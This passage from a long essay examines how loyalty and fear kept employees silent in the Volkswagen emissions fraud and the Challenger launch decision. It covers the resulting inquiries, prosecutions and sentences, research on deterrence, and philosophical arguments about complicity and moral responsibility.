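In the first study, 228 American workers answered two surveys about three weeks apart. People who suspected that colleagues might ignore or avoid them were somewhat more likely to report acts such as withholding information from another team to put their own ahead. The link appeared only among those with a strong need to belong. Because these acts targeted rival teams in the same organisation, they might have harmed the employer.

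The second study was an experiment with 100 people in groups of four. After talking for 15 minutes, the members of each group voted on which three of them would take part in a later group task. The researchers invented the results. They told some participants that only one other member had voted for them and others that everyone had, and said that a final vote would follow. Each participant then had three minutes to solve ten anagrams in a competition against another group, and reported their own score. The anagrams had no solutions, so any claim to have solved one was a lie.

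Some participants competed for a bonus of £2 for each of the other members and nothing for themselves. Those at risk of exclusion claimed an average of 2.6 anagrams, compared with 1.1 for those who felt safe. Other participants competed for a bonus that only they would receive. Among them, those at risk claimed an average of 1.0 and those who felt safe claimed 1.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Being at risk made people cheat more for the group but not for themselves, and again only if they had a strong need to belong.

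This is close to the behaviour of employees who do wrong without personal gain. The cheats earned no money from their lies, but they knew that the others would see their scores before voting again. The people who lied most were those the group seemed about to drop, which differs from the usual account of identification, in which the most attached members are the most dangerous. The evidence is fairly thin, since the main results only just reached statistical significance and each condition had about 25 people. The experiment also involved strangers and small sums.

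Nobody has shown that any engineer at Volkswagen or Thiokol felt at risk of exclusion. If one did, his colleagues would probably have seen him only as unusually committed to the team.

### The climate at Volkswagen

Reports that fear had contributed to the emissions fraud appeared within weeks of its exposure. In October 2015 IOL published a Reuters story based on interviews with five former executives and industry observers, who said Martin Winterkorn's management had created a climate of fear. One former executive said people's pulses rose when they had to see him, and he could become loud and "quite demeaning" if they brought bad news. A former sales executive said those who disliked the pressure left or were "performance-managed out of the business".

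Bernd Osterloh, who represented employees on Volkswagen's supervisory board, made a similar point when he wrote to staff on 24 September 2015. He said the company needed a climate "in which problems aren't hidden" and employees were free to argue with their superiors.

The fear may have begun before Winterkorn became chief executive. Fortune (2015) reported that many stories circulated in the industry about engineers who trembled before presenting to his mentor, Ferdinand Piëch, because they knew he might fire them on the spot. Piëch ran Volkswagen and then chaired its supervisory board until April 2015.

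Winterkorn rejected this picture, telling a committee of the German parliament that there had certainly been no reign of terror, that his door had always been open, and that he had never felt people were afraid to tell him unpleasant things (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 20. Sitzung*, 2017). He was under investigation at the time and had every reason to say so. He may also have believed it, since people are unlikely to tell a boss that they fear him. Klaus Bischoff, Volkswagen's head of design, whom Winterkorn had barked at in a widely watched video, told Reuters that Winterkorn lost his temper but could be very kind, and that it was wrong to call him intimidating.

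Volkswagen would not tell Reuters whether its culture or Winterkorn's style had played a part. *VW releases internal probe findings* (Cottrell and Dahl, 2015) reports that in December 2015 the new chief executive, Matthias Müller, blamed wrongdoing by individuals, poor procedures and a "willingness in some departments to ignore the rules". The chairman said there was no evidence against members of either board. Just Auto quotes the company as describing "a mindset in some areas" that had tolerated breaches.

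Volkswagen's explanation was that a department tolerated rule-breaking, which would have made employees comfortable cheating. This is almost the opposite of a climate of fear, in which employees cheat because they dare not admit failure. Both could have been true if engineers feared their superiors but no longer worried about the regulators. The company's explanation also had the advantage of placing the fault well below the board.

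The simplest version of the fear theory doesn't fit the dates well. The Volkswagen brand's engineers began work on the defeat device in 2006, when Winterkorn was running Audi, and he became chief executive of the group in 2007. Fear of him could help to explain why each later manager chose to hide the device, but it doesn't explain the original decision well. Piëch was at the group throughout, but the stories about him are secondhand.

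The witnesses also spoke after the scandal broke, and they mostly described anger about sales, design or paint. Some of the engineers who worked on the device complained to their own supervisors in 2006, and others did so later, so fear did not stop them from complaining. If fear was important, it may have affected the supervisors more, because they would have had to tell senior management. Uwe Jean Heuser, economics editor of the weekly *Die Zeit*, was not convinced that bullied engineers had cheated to keep their jobs, according to MPR News' *How VW's drive to be No. 1 may have put it in reverse* (2015). He put more weight on the ambition of Piëch, Winterkorn and the engineers around them to build the world's biggest carmaker.

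### When loyalty produces dissent

Loyalty can also make people object. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyal members are reluctant to leave, so they have more reason to speak up. Managers are more likely to listen if they think the critic might otherwise leave.

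Hirschman knew that this could fail. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance, while the officials told themselves that things would be worse if they resigned. Something similar may have happened to Boisjoly, whose managers had been hearing about the seals for months. Milliken and colleagues add that later research based on Hirschman's theory found that dissatisfied people often did not speak up.

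The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms, but will challenge a norm they believe is harming the group. Weakly attached members who dislike the same norm have less reason to challenge it, so they go along with it or withdraw. Packer and Alison Chasteen tested this in 2010 and found that strongly identified members were more willing to express disagreement when they thought about harm to the group than when they thought about harm to individuals.

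Boisjoly's warning that Thiokol might lose the motor contract over the seals is what Packer would expect from a loyal critic. Volkswagen is harder to reconcile with his view, because by April 2014 its staff had estimated what discovery might cost and knew that the fraud endangered the company, yet they used the warning to prepare better excuses. But by then, confessing would have caused the harm they feared. Loyalty to the company is a good reason to oppose a fraud before it starts, but it can become a reason to hide one that has gone on for years.

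Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) found that loyalty discouraged whistleblowing. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. When asked to describe a time they had reported wrongdoing or failed to, those who had reported it wrote more about fairness and less about loyalty than those who had not. In other experiments, people who had just written an essay praising fairness were more willing to report others than those who had written one praising loyalty.

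These findings don't necessarily contradict Packer's. He was mainly interested in people who criticise their group from within, whereas a whistleblower may expose the group, or a colleague, to punishment. Loyalty could lead an engineer to argue with his boss for a year but also stop him from calling a regulator. Waytz and colleagues also set loyalty against fairness, so it is hard to say what someone who cares deeply about both would do.

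### Telling fear from loyalty

The best way to tell whether fear or loyalty keeps an employee silent is to see what he does when speaking up no longer puts his career at risk. A frightened employee will probably speak up once he has a guaranteed job or an anonymous channel, or after he retires. A loyal one will probably stay quiet, unless he has come to think the truth will help the company.

In November 2015, Volkswagen promised employees covered by its wage agreements that it would not dismiss them if they came forward with information about the emissions fraud by the end of the month. About 50 reportedly did. This suggests that fear of dismissal had kept some of them quiet. But the fraud was already public and the company was now asking for information, so loyalty could also have led employees to speak. Volkswagen also could not protect anyone from prosecution.

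Whom an employee was willing to tell can also suggest whether he acted out of loyalty or fear. An employee who warns his superiors but lies to outsiders is probably protecting the company, while one who complains to colleagues but never to his boss is probably protecting himself. The motive of the Volkswagen employees who asked for a more senior manager to approve the steering-wheel check is unclear. They may have hoped that he would stop the work, or they may only have wanted someone else to take the blame.

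Fear can push people towards dissent too. McDonald told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He feared the consequences of agreeing, and had probably thought further ahead than the men who feared upsetting a customer.

### What gets people to speak

Morrison and Milliken advise managers to ask for criticism regularly, reward people who bring risky information, and provide anonymous channels. If silence has already set in, they suggest replacing the top managers. This advice is sensible, but they drew it from their theory and did not test it.

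There is better evidence that people speak more freely when they have an ally. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others had all given the same wrong answer. When one of the others gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Their careers were not at stake, but the result suggests that Reinartz would have done better to ask each engineer by name than to put one question to everyone on the call, because the first engineer to object might have made it easier for the next.

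Money also seems to encourage employees to report fraud. American law allows private citizens to sue over frauds against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such lawsuits are common, compared with 14% in industries where they were not available. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. A reward offsets the harm of retaliation without making retaliation less likely.

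Legal protection is harder to assess, because it changes what employees do only if they trust it. Volkswagen says in *To our stakeholders* that it overhauled its whistleblower system after the diesel scandal. It later dismissed two senior managers for passing internal audit reports about its Crafter and Grand California vans to public authorities and the media, which it considered a serious breach of duty. The managers say that they had first reported problems internally, that the company pressured them, and that Germany's whistleblower law protects them.

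According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gericht*, a labour court in Braunschweig decided that Volkswagen had missed the deadline for dismissing the managers without notice but could dismiss them with notice. In autumn 2026 the court awarded them about €200,000 and €300,000 in back pay and refused to make them tell Volkswagen exactly what they had reported. Volkswagen plans to appeal against the latest ruling. Two courts have rejected the managers' claim for millions in damages, which is now before Germany's Federal Labour Court.

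## How inquiries and courts assigned blame

No prosecutor charged anyone over the Challenger launch. Volkswagen's emissions fraud led to guilty pleas and convictions in two countries, and two more trials began in Germany in November 2026. Much of the difference is that investigators could prove that people at Volkswagen knew they were deceiving regulators, but had no comparable proof that anyone who approved the launch expected the seals to fail.

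### The Rogers Commission's verdict

President Reagan had asked the commission to establish the cause of the accident and recommend changes, not to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In its June 1986 report, the commission called the disaster "an accident rooted in history". NASA's managers had known since 1977 that the joint was flawed, and neither they nor Thiokol had responded adequately.

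Most of the findings are about organisations. The commission blamed the launch decision on "failures in communication" and on a management structure that let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a customer. It also faulted NASA headquarters, which had received a briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985 that the commission thought was detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

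The commission was more reserved about individuals. It described what each manager had said and done, but its criticisms usually didn't name the person responsible. For instance, it found that launch constraints had apparently been waived at the expense of flight safety, and Mulloy had waived the constraint on the O-rings. It also criticised the failure to pass on the engineers' objections, which was mainly Mulloy's and Reinartz's. It came closest to asking for dismissals when it told NASA to end Marshall's isolation, "whether by changes of personnel, organization, indoctrination or all three".

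Richard Feynman wanted harsher criticism and threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his observations, which became an appendix. He wrote that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". He left open whether the managers were deceiving other people or themselves, which a criminal court would have had to settle.

Thiokol's contract required it to give up $10 million of its incentive fee and formally accept legal liability if a failure caused deaths. Thiokol agreed to give up the money, and in return NASA did not make it accept liability. The sum was little more than 1% of the contract's original value.

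A prosecutor could have considered manslaughter, which does not require an intention to kill but usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. The prosecutor would have had to show that a particular person had disregarded a grave risk, but four managers at Thiokol and several at NASA had each contributed to the decision. Each could have said he had relied on someone else's judgement, and the commission thought that the managers had apparently not seen the earlier damage as critical.

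### The American cases against Volkswagen

In January 2017 American prosecutors charged Volkswagen with conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. The company pleaded guilty and, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, three years' probation and an outside monitor for at least three years. The penalty came to about $4,700 for each car sold in America with the software. Prosecutors did not ask the criminal court to order compensation, partly because there were too many victims, but Volkswagen compensated owners through civil settlements. *VW-Dieselskandal* (Knauth, 2026) puts the company's American fines and compensation at more than $20 billion.

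James Liang was the first Volkswagen employee to face prosecution. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and gave prosecutors long interviews, which helped them charge others. His lawyer, Daniel Nixon, asked for probation and 1,500 hours of community service. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000.

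Nixon attributed Liang's actions to "misguided loyalty." The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* reports that he also said Liang had followed orders to keep his job and support his family. This second argument is about fear, and it fits awkwardly with the first because a man who cheats out of devotion to his employer does not need the threat of dismissal.

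Judge Cox held Liang's wish to keep his job against him. The Truth About Cars' *Former Volkswagen Diesel Engineer Headed to the Big House* reports that Cox mentioned Liang's California home and his salary of about $250,000, and said that Liang "didn't want to walk away from this lifestyle". The judge and the lawyer may have been describing the same motive, since fear of losing a job includes fear of losing its pay. But someone with a large salary can usually afford to resign more easily than someone with a small one.

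Mark Chutkow, one of the prosecutors, called Liang's engineering skill "pivotal". The prosecutors also wanted to deter others. Daniel Lemisch, the acting US attorney, warned car engineers and executives to "think twice" before they knowingly broke American law to help their employer, according to the US Department of Justice. He was addressing people like Liang, who break the law mainly for their company's profit.

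Liang's sentence may also discourage other insiders from cooperating. Prosecutors depend on insiders to explain a fraud and usually reward their cooperation by asking for a shorter sentence, but Liang cooperated and still received more than the prosecutors had requested.

Police arrested Oliver Schmidt at Miami airport in January 2017 as he was about to fly home to Germany. He pleaded guilty that August to conspiracy and to breaking the Clean Air Act, and Judge Cox sentenced him to seven years. Schmidt had written to Cox that he felt misused by his company, and that supervisors and an in-house lawyer had approved the script he followed with regulators. His sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Liang had worked on the device from the start and Schmidt's documented role was in the cover-up. Schmidt's higher rank and Liang's early cooperation probably explain much of the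 difference.

Chance also affected who was punished. American prosecutors charged Winterkorn and several other executives and managers too, but most of them lived in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. The prosecutors could reach Liang because he had moved to California for the company, and Schmidt because he had taken a holiday in Florida. Neither man had run engine development or the company.

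### The German trials

Germany's first convictions came later, in June 2023, when a Munich court sentenced three former Audi managers and engineers, all of whom had confessed. DW's *Ex-Audi boss given suspended sentence in 'dieselgate' case* (2023) reports that Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, admitted letting cars with the software stay on sale after the scandal became public. His appeal was still pending in May 2025.

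That month, a court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, found four of the company's former managers guilty of what dpa-AFX quotes as an especially serious case of fraud. The sentences in both countries were:

| Defendant and former position | Court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt, head of Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in Michigan | Detroit, 2017 | 84 months in prison |
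| Rupert Stadler, chief executive of Audi | Munich, 2023 | 21 months suspended, €1.1 million |
| Wolfgang Hatz, head of engine development at Audi | Munich, 2023 | 24 months suspended, €400,000 |
| "P", leading engineer at Audi | Munich, 2023 | 21 months suspended, €50,000 |
| Jens Hadler, head of diesel engine development at Volkswagen | Braunschweig, 2025 | 54 months in prison (not final) |
| "Hanno J", head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 31 months in prison (not final) |
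| Department head for diesel emissions control | Braunschweig, 2025 | 22 months suspended (not final) |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser, head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, 2025 | 15 months suspended (not final) |

The Guardian's *Four former Volkswagen managers convicted of fraud in ‘dieselgate’ trial* (2025) gives Neusser's position and sentence, and Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal* gives the department head's responsibilities. German courts can suspend only prison sentences of two years or less, so the men who received the two shortest sentences in Braunschweig avoided prison.

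Connor reports that the Braunschweig prosecutors had asked for prison terms of two to four years and considered probation appropriate for only one defendant. The court therefore gave Hadler a harsher sentence than they had requested and one of the others a more lenient one. The defence had wanted three acquittals and a warning.

Higher rank did not always bring a heavier sentence. Neusser, the most senior defendant in Braunschweig, received the lightest one. In Munich, Audi's chief executive, Stadler, and one of his engineers received suspended sentences of equal length, though Stadler had to pay 22 times as much. The department head in Braunschweig had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, which may have earned him a lighter sentence.

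The defendants in Braunschweig blamed one another and especially Winterkorn. According to heise's *Former VW managers sentenced to prison and suspended sentences*, the engineers said their superiors had imposed the cheating over their objections. Management said it had only told them to solve the problems and had never insisted on an illegal solution.

Both accounts could be true of different levels of the company. A director who demands a clean, cheap and powerful engine, and never asks how his engineers managed it, can end up with a fraud he did not order. But this does not excuse the managers just above the engineers, because a head of engine development knowingly overruled the engineers' objections in 2006. Middle managers were under pressure and passed it on, so they could present themselves in court as subordinates even if they had given orders.

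The four convicted men see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed. As of early November 2026, no decision was expected soon, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. Until the verdict becomes final, the men are presumed innocent, and the two sentenced to prison do not have to begin serving their sentences. Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025) reported that Volkswagen stressed the case was against individuals. It was, but the company had already pleaded guilty in America and paid large fines in Germany.

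Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the four, but the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial opened in September 2024 and stopped after a few days when he had an accident. The court has since provisionally halted the case because he is unfit to stand trial. He has denied any criminal responsibility, and heise reports that he described himself as an innocent victim of his employees. A court may never decide whether he knew about the defeat devices.

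Two further fraud trials began in November 2025 and April 2026. A fourth, against three former executives, was due to open on 2 November 2026, but one defendant did not appear and the judge adjourned it until 5 November. Prosecutors accuse the three of helping to develop the device or failing to stop its development, and one of them also of giving false testimony. They dropped proceedings against the other eight of the original eleven suspects in return for payments, without a finding of guilt.

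The fifth and last large trial opened on 24 November 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the defendants are six former managers and employees. The court had dropped the case against a seventh, subject to conditions. Prosecutors say the six knew about the device and breached their duty by not stopping the production and sale of more than nine million vehicles. They too are presumed innocent. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, the last in December 2028, about 22 years after Volkswagen's engineers began work on the device.

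### Motive, orders, knowledge and rank

Criminal law separates intention from motive, so prosecutors have to prove that Liang meant to help deceive the regulators, but not why. German fraud law does require the offender to have wanted an unlawful financial benefit "for himself or a third person", but the third person can be his employer. An engineer who lies only out of loyalty to Volkswagen can therefore still be guilty of fraud.

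Loyalty can still affect the sentence, because judges in both countries may consider why someone broke the law. A judge may think a loyal offender is less wicked than a greedy one, or more dangerous because he would do the same again if his employer asked.

A civilian employee cannot use a superior's order as a defence, since he has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. Threats can be a defence, but generally only threats of death or serious injury, so fear of dismissal is not enough. Orders matter more when a judge decides how large a part someone played. American sentencing guidelines allow a shorter sentence for a minor participant, so Liang's lawyer, Nixon, argued that he was not the "mastermind", while the prosecutor, Chutkow, said he was pivotal. The judge, Cox, called him an "important member" of the conspiracy, according to The Wall Street Journal.

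What an employee knew usually matters most. A programmer who wrote a small piece of the Volkswagen software without learning its purpose did not commit fraud or join a conspiracy, however useful his work was. This gives employees of a large organisation a reason not to ask questions. American courts try to remove that reason by treating deliberate ignorance of an obvious fact as knowledge. The rule would apply to a manager who suspected a defeat device and made sure nobody told him. It would be much harder to apply to the Challenger managers, because they heard the warning in full and disagreed with it.

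Rank can work for or against a defendant. Senior people are further from the details, so prosecutors find it harder to prove what they knew. Liang attended technical meetings and calibrated the device himself, whereas the case against Winterkorn depends on what he read and what others told him. But a senior manager can also be guilty of failing to act. German law punishes this if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm, and someone with authority over production is more likely to have had that duty than an engineer at a test bench. The charges in the November 2026 trial rely on this principle, and Stadler's confession also concerned a failure to act.

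### Whether punishment deters

Lemisch's message is based on the assumption that an engineer who thinks about prison will refuse to take part. If engineers are amoral calculators, the threat of prison should be very effective, because they receive so little of the gain from the fraud. Suppose an engineer expects to gain half a year's salary from helping with a fraud, and would give up ten years' salary to avoid prison. He should refuse if he thinks the chance of prison is above 5% (0.5/10).

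Fraud was already a crime in 2006, and Volkswagen's engineers still went ahead with the defeat device. They may have thought that discovery was very unlikely, that only the company would be punished, or that the decision was not theirs. They may not have thought about prison at all. Longer prison sentences would deter only people who think about punishment and believe they could face it.

Vaughan found little in the research to support relying on punishment. Peter Grabosky found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases, but those cases involved public bodies, which do not compete for profit, so the finding is weaker evidence about Volkswagen. Deterrence also does not require careful weighing, since fear of prison can keep someone out of a fraud even if he has not estimated any probabilities.

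Other studies in Vaughan's review looked at what offenders did after punishment. David Weisburd and colleagues followed white-collar offenders for ten and a half years and found no sign that prison had made them less likely to offend again. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper found only weak evidence that punished companies behaved better. These findings have little bearing on Liang's sentence. He was 63 and had agreed to leave the United States after prison, so he was unlikely to repeat the offense. The sentence Cox imposed could mainly deter other people, an effect that studies of reoffending do not measure.

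Grabosky also reviewed several studies in 1995 and found that a threatening approach by regulators sometimes made companies comply less. However, James March and Zur Shapira found that managers pay more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to how likely it is, and take fewer risks when the stakes are high. Vaughan cites this research to show that managers do not calculate as the model assumes, but it is also a reason to think that a well-publicised prison sentence might deter managers, even if few offenders go to prison.

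Simpson and other researchers reviewed the evidence again in 2016, with more studies. They found that punishment alone had little consistent effect on corporate crime, while combining measures such as regular inspections, advice and penalties did better. This is consistent with Vaughan's doubts, but it doesn't show that prison is useless, because penalties were often part of the combinations that worked.

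The Volkswagen case also suggests that the threat of prison gives people a reason not to join a fraud, but gives those who have already joined a reason to conceal it. By 2014 and 2015, employees were clearly thinking about the consequences of discovery, but hiding what they had done seemed safest. Leniency for people who confess early could help, but Cox showed little when he sentenced Liang.

Heavier penalties would probably have done even less to stop the Challenger launch. Vaughan argues that deterrence fails when people no longer see a practice as deviant, because they do not think they are risking punishment. The managers already had strong reasons to avoid a disaster, which would kill seven people and badly damage both organisations. If those reasons did not make them wait for warmer weather, a possible prison sentence is unlikely to have done so.

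## Whether loyal participants are morally responsible

The courts could find Volkswagen's engineers guilty without deciding why they had cheated, and no court considered whether the Challenger launch was a crime. Whether these people deserve moral blame is a separate question, because people can do great wrong legally, and someone who breaks the law may be blameless.

### Knowledge, control and contribution

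According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. When many people cause a harm together, most philosophers also require that the person contributed to it.

It is hard to settle how much a person must have known to be morally responsible for a harm. Suppose John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be responsible, John may need to have known what the button did, that pressing it was wrong, what might follow, and that he could have left it alone. Some philosophers think he must have foreseen an injury like Mary's, while others require only that he foresaw someone might get hurt. This difference matters for Challenger because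 nearly all of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a disaster, though anyone who had understood the warning knew that a disaster was possible.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether that person acted from ignorance or compulsion. He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the group as a whole.

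Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, advises describing the outcome as narrowly as possible. Nobody alone caused the Volkswagen scandal, but a particular head of engine development told engineers in 2012 to destroy a document. Thompson admits that the harm may still be far greater than everyone's individual faults added together. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers with the power to correct dangerous structures, so that we know whom to blame if they don't. NASA's leaders would have been candidates for such blame in 2003, because the Rogers Commission had told the agency in 1986 to make its safety staff independent.

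The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further, arguing in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) that a person is accountable for a joint wrong "independently of the actual difference I make". His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 men flew in about 1,000 planes, and the firestorm would have killed as many people if any one plane had not flown, so no individual man made a difference. Kutz still holds each man accountable because he intentionally took part in what they did together.

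One objection to Kutz is that a man whose bombs set fire to a street helped to cause the firestorm, even if it would have happened without him, so we can blame him and still hold that blame requires causation. Kutz can reply with cases where a participant's contribution causes nothing. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who asks local criminals for money to hire an assassin. Hundreds give, and the villain collects far more than the assassin charges. One donor's money may go unspent, but he still seems to share the blame for the murder. Bazargan-Forward explains this by what the participants authorise one another to do. If someone agrees to pursue a goal at my request, I can be liable for what he foreseeably does to achieve it. This fits the Volkswagen manager who told his engineers to continue and not get caught, because they then acted on his behalf as well as their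 own.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They separate accomplices, who contribute to someone else's wrong, from co-principals, who carry out the wrong themselves. An accomplice doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose. It is enough that he knew, or could and should have known, that he was contributing to a wrong. How much blame he deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible he was for his own act, how much he contributed, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives a formula that can be rearranged as

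blame = R × (B × C + S)

where R is responsibility, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the contribution and S is the shared purpose. If someone acted under a threat that nobody could be expected to resist, R is zero and he deserves no blame, however much he contributed. If he was responsible and contributed but did not share the purpose, he still deserves some.

All these writers have to deal with the employee who says he only did his own job. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit, even if he dislikes the mines, because he keeps working with the company. Kutz also discusses Miriam, a pacifist whose laboratory research the Defense Department funds. He argues that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, and that she could not sincerely believe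 otherwise.

Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, replies that people can believe almost anything about themselves if they are good enough at self-deception. She would ask instead whether a person's description of his job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the practice he belongs to. A Volkswagen test engineer might have sincerely believed he was just calibrating engines, but he was adjusting a function whose only use was to recognise an official test, which is not ordinary calibration.

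### "I did not know"

The philosopher Gideon Rosen has turned this everyday excuse into an argument that we should hardly ever blame anyone. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets it out in detail. In a shorter form, it goes:

1. A person is directly to blame for a wrong act only if he knows, when he acts, that he should not do it.
2. If he doesn't know, he is to blame only if his ignorance is his own fault.
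3. His ignorance is his own fault only if he earlier neglected to find out or think about something, knowing that he should.
4. If he did not realise at the time that he was neglecting anything, we have to ask whether that ignorance was his fault, and so on back into his past.
5. Blame therefore always depends on a moment when someone knowingly acted against his own better judgement.
6. We can never be confident that such a moment occurred, so we should suspend judgement.

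Rosen applies this to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he describes a Sumerian lord who owns slaves in a society where nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord does a terrible wrong, but it would have taken a moral genius to see it. Rosen thinks we can condemn the slavery without blaming the lord.

FitzPatrick finds the last step the easiest to reject. People often feel guilty or ashamed while doing something, which is good evidence that they know it is wrong. Similarly, a supervisor at Volkswagen who ordered the destruction of a document probably knew what outsiders would think of it, though he may have been afraid of them rather than ashamed.

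He also argues that ignorance is culpable if we could reasonably have expected the person to do better, even if it doesn't go back to a knowing failure. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who is sure that he is in the right. Potter could have learned otherwise, since he lived among people who disagreed with him, but he was too arrogant to listen. He would never have trusted a single biased source about the stock market, so he knew how to test a belief, but he didn't apply the same standard to his morals.

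The Challenger managers made a comparable mistake about a matter of fact. They demanded strong evidence for the engineers' warning, then accepted the case for launching after half an hour without asking the engineers to check it, even though they knew what careful testing looked like. If FitzPatrick is right, they can be to blame even if they sincerely thought the launch was safe, as Vaughan argues.

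At Volkswagen, the people who began the work knew the facts, so they could only have been ignorant about whether it was wrong. Perhaps some of them thought the American limits were unreasonable and that evading them was harmless. But unlike the Sumerian lord, they had colleagues who told them, in 2006, that the device was wrong. Harman (2011), in *Does moral ignorance exculpate?*, would not excuse them even if nobody had objected. She argues that many people who act wrongly are to blame even if they believe their actions are permissible and were not careless in forming that belief. Other philosophers on this side say that people are to blame if they know the facts that make an act wrong, such as that it deceives people and pollutes their air.

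Ignorance is a better excuse for people who had only a small part in the work, unless they deliberately avoided learning more. FitzPatrick cites Thomas Aquinas, who called choosing not to know in order to have an excuse "affected ignorance." Dennis Thompson holds executives to a higher standard. An executive can be at fault without foreseeing what a particular subordinate will do. If he rewards people for finishing quickly, he should know that they may neglect safety, and he is at fault if he takes no precautions.

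### "Almost anyone would have done it"

Situationists are psychologists and philosophers who think that circumstances explain much more of people's behaviour, and character much less, than we usually assume. Warmke (2022) reviews the evidence in *Responsibility and Situationism*. In one experiment, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in an alley. Of those who thought they had plenty of time, 63% offered to help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. In another, with about 40 people, 88% of those who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only 4% of the others did.

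The philosopher John Doris has used such findings to question whether people have stable characters. He and Dominic Murphy argue that soldiers who commit atrocities often have an excuse, because the pressures of war impair their moral judgement. An employee could similarly argue that if finding a coin or being late for an appointment can decide whether a decent person helps someone, an impatient customer and a demanding boss could surely make him approve a launch.

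Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, accepts much of the psychology but denies that it excuses people. He thinks people are responsible if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This means they were able to recognise and respond to reasons, and other people had not deprived them of every reasonable alternative. He excuses some soldiers because the heat of battle can take away their ability to recognise and respond to reasons. But the students who were running late could still have noticed the man and stopped. The 90% who walked past failed to use this ability; they had not lost it.

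Warmke agrees that the experiments make people look bad without showing that they generally cannot respond to reasons. He notes that even Milgram's experimenter did not coerce anyone. Most of Milgram's participants across the whole series refused at some point. Talbert, in *Situationism, Normative Competence, and Responsibility for Wartime Behavior*, argues that soldiers can be responsible even when their capacity for moral judgement is badly impaired. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, takes the threat to responsibility more seriously. He thinks it can largely be answered, but only if we give up some familiar assumptions about what responsible people are like.

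These replies don't quite remove the worry. If nine in ten people fail in some situation, succeeding must be difficult, and we usually blame people less for failing at difficult things. Pressure is also harder to resist when people don't notice it. Lund recognised only days later that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. This is a reason to blame him less, but it doesn't excuse him completely, because Boisjoly noticed the change during the call.

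Volkswagen's engineers have much less claim to this excuse, because they had years to think about what they were doing. Pressure that might confuse someone for half an hour is unlikely to do so for nine years.

### "Someone else would have done it"

In a large organisation, a harmful project would often go ahead even if one employee refused to take part. If Liang had refused to calibrate the software, Volkswagen could probably have found another engineer. If Lund had refused to change his recommendation, Mason might have overruled him.

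Dennis Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one participant, it works for all of them. Liang could say that a colleague would have replaced him, and the colleague could say the same about the next engineer. If we accepted this each time, dozens of people could carry out a fraud and none of them would be to blame. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same.

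Kutz rejects the excuse more simply, since he doesn't think blame depends on making a difference. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), he argues that to be an accomplice in law, a person need only have done something that could have helped cause the crime. Lepora and Goodin leave some room for the excuse. According to notes on their book, they call a contribution more "central" the more likely it is that the wrong can't be committed without it. If there was a 90% chance that any launch would need Lund's consent and a 10% chance that Mason would go ahead without it, the centrality of Lund's consent would be 0.9. If a company had ten equally willing programmers to choose from, each one's contribution would be much less central.

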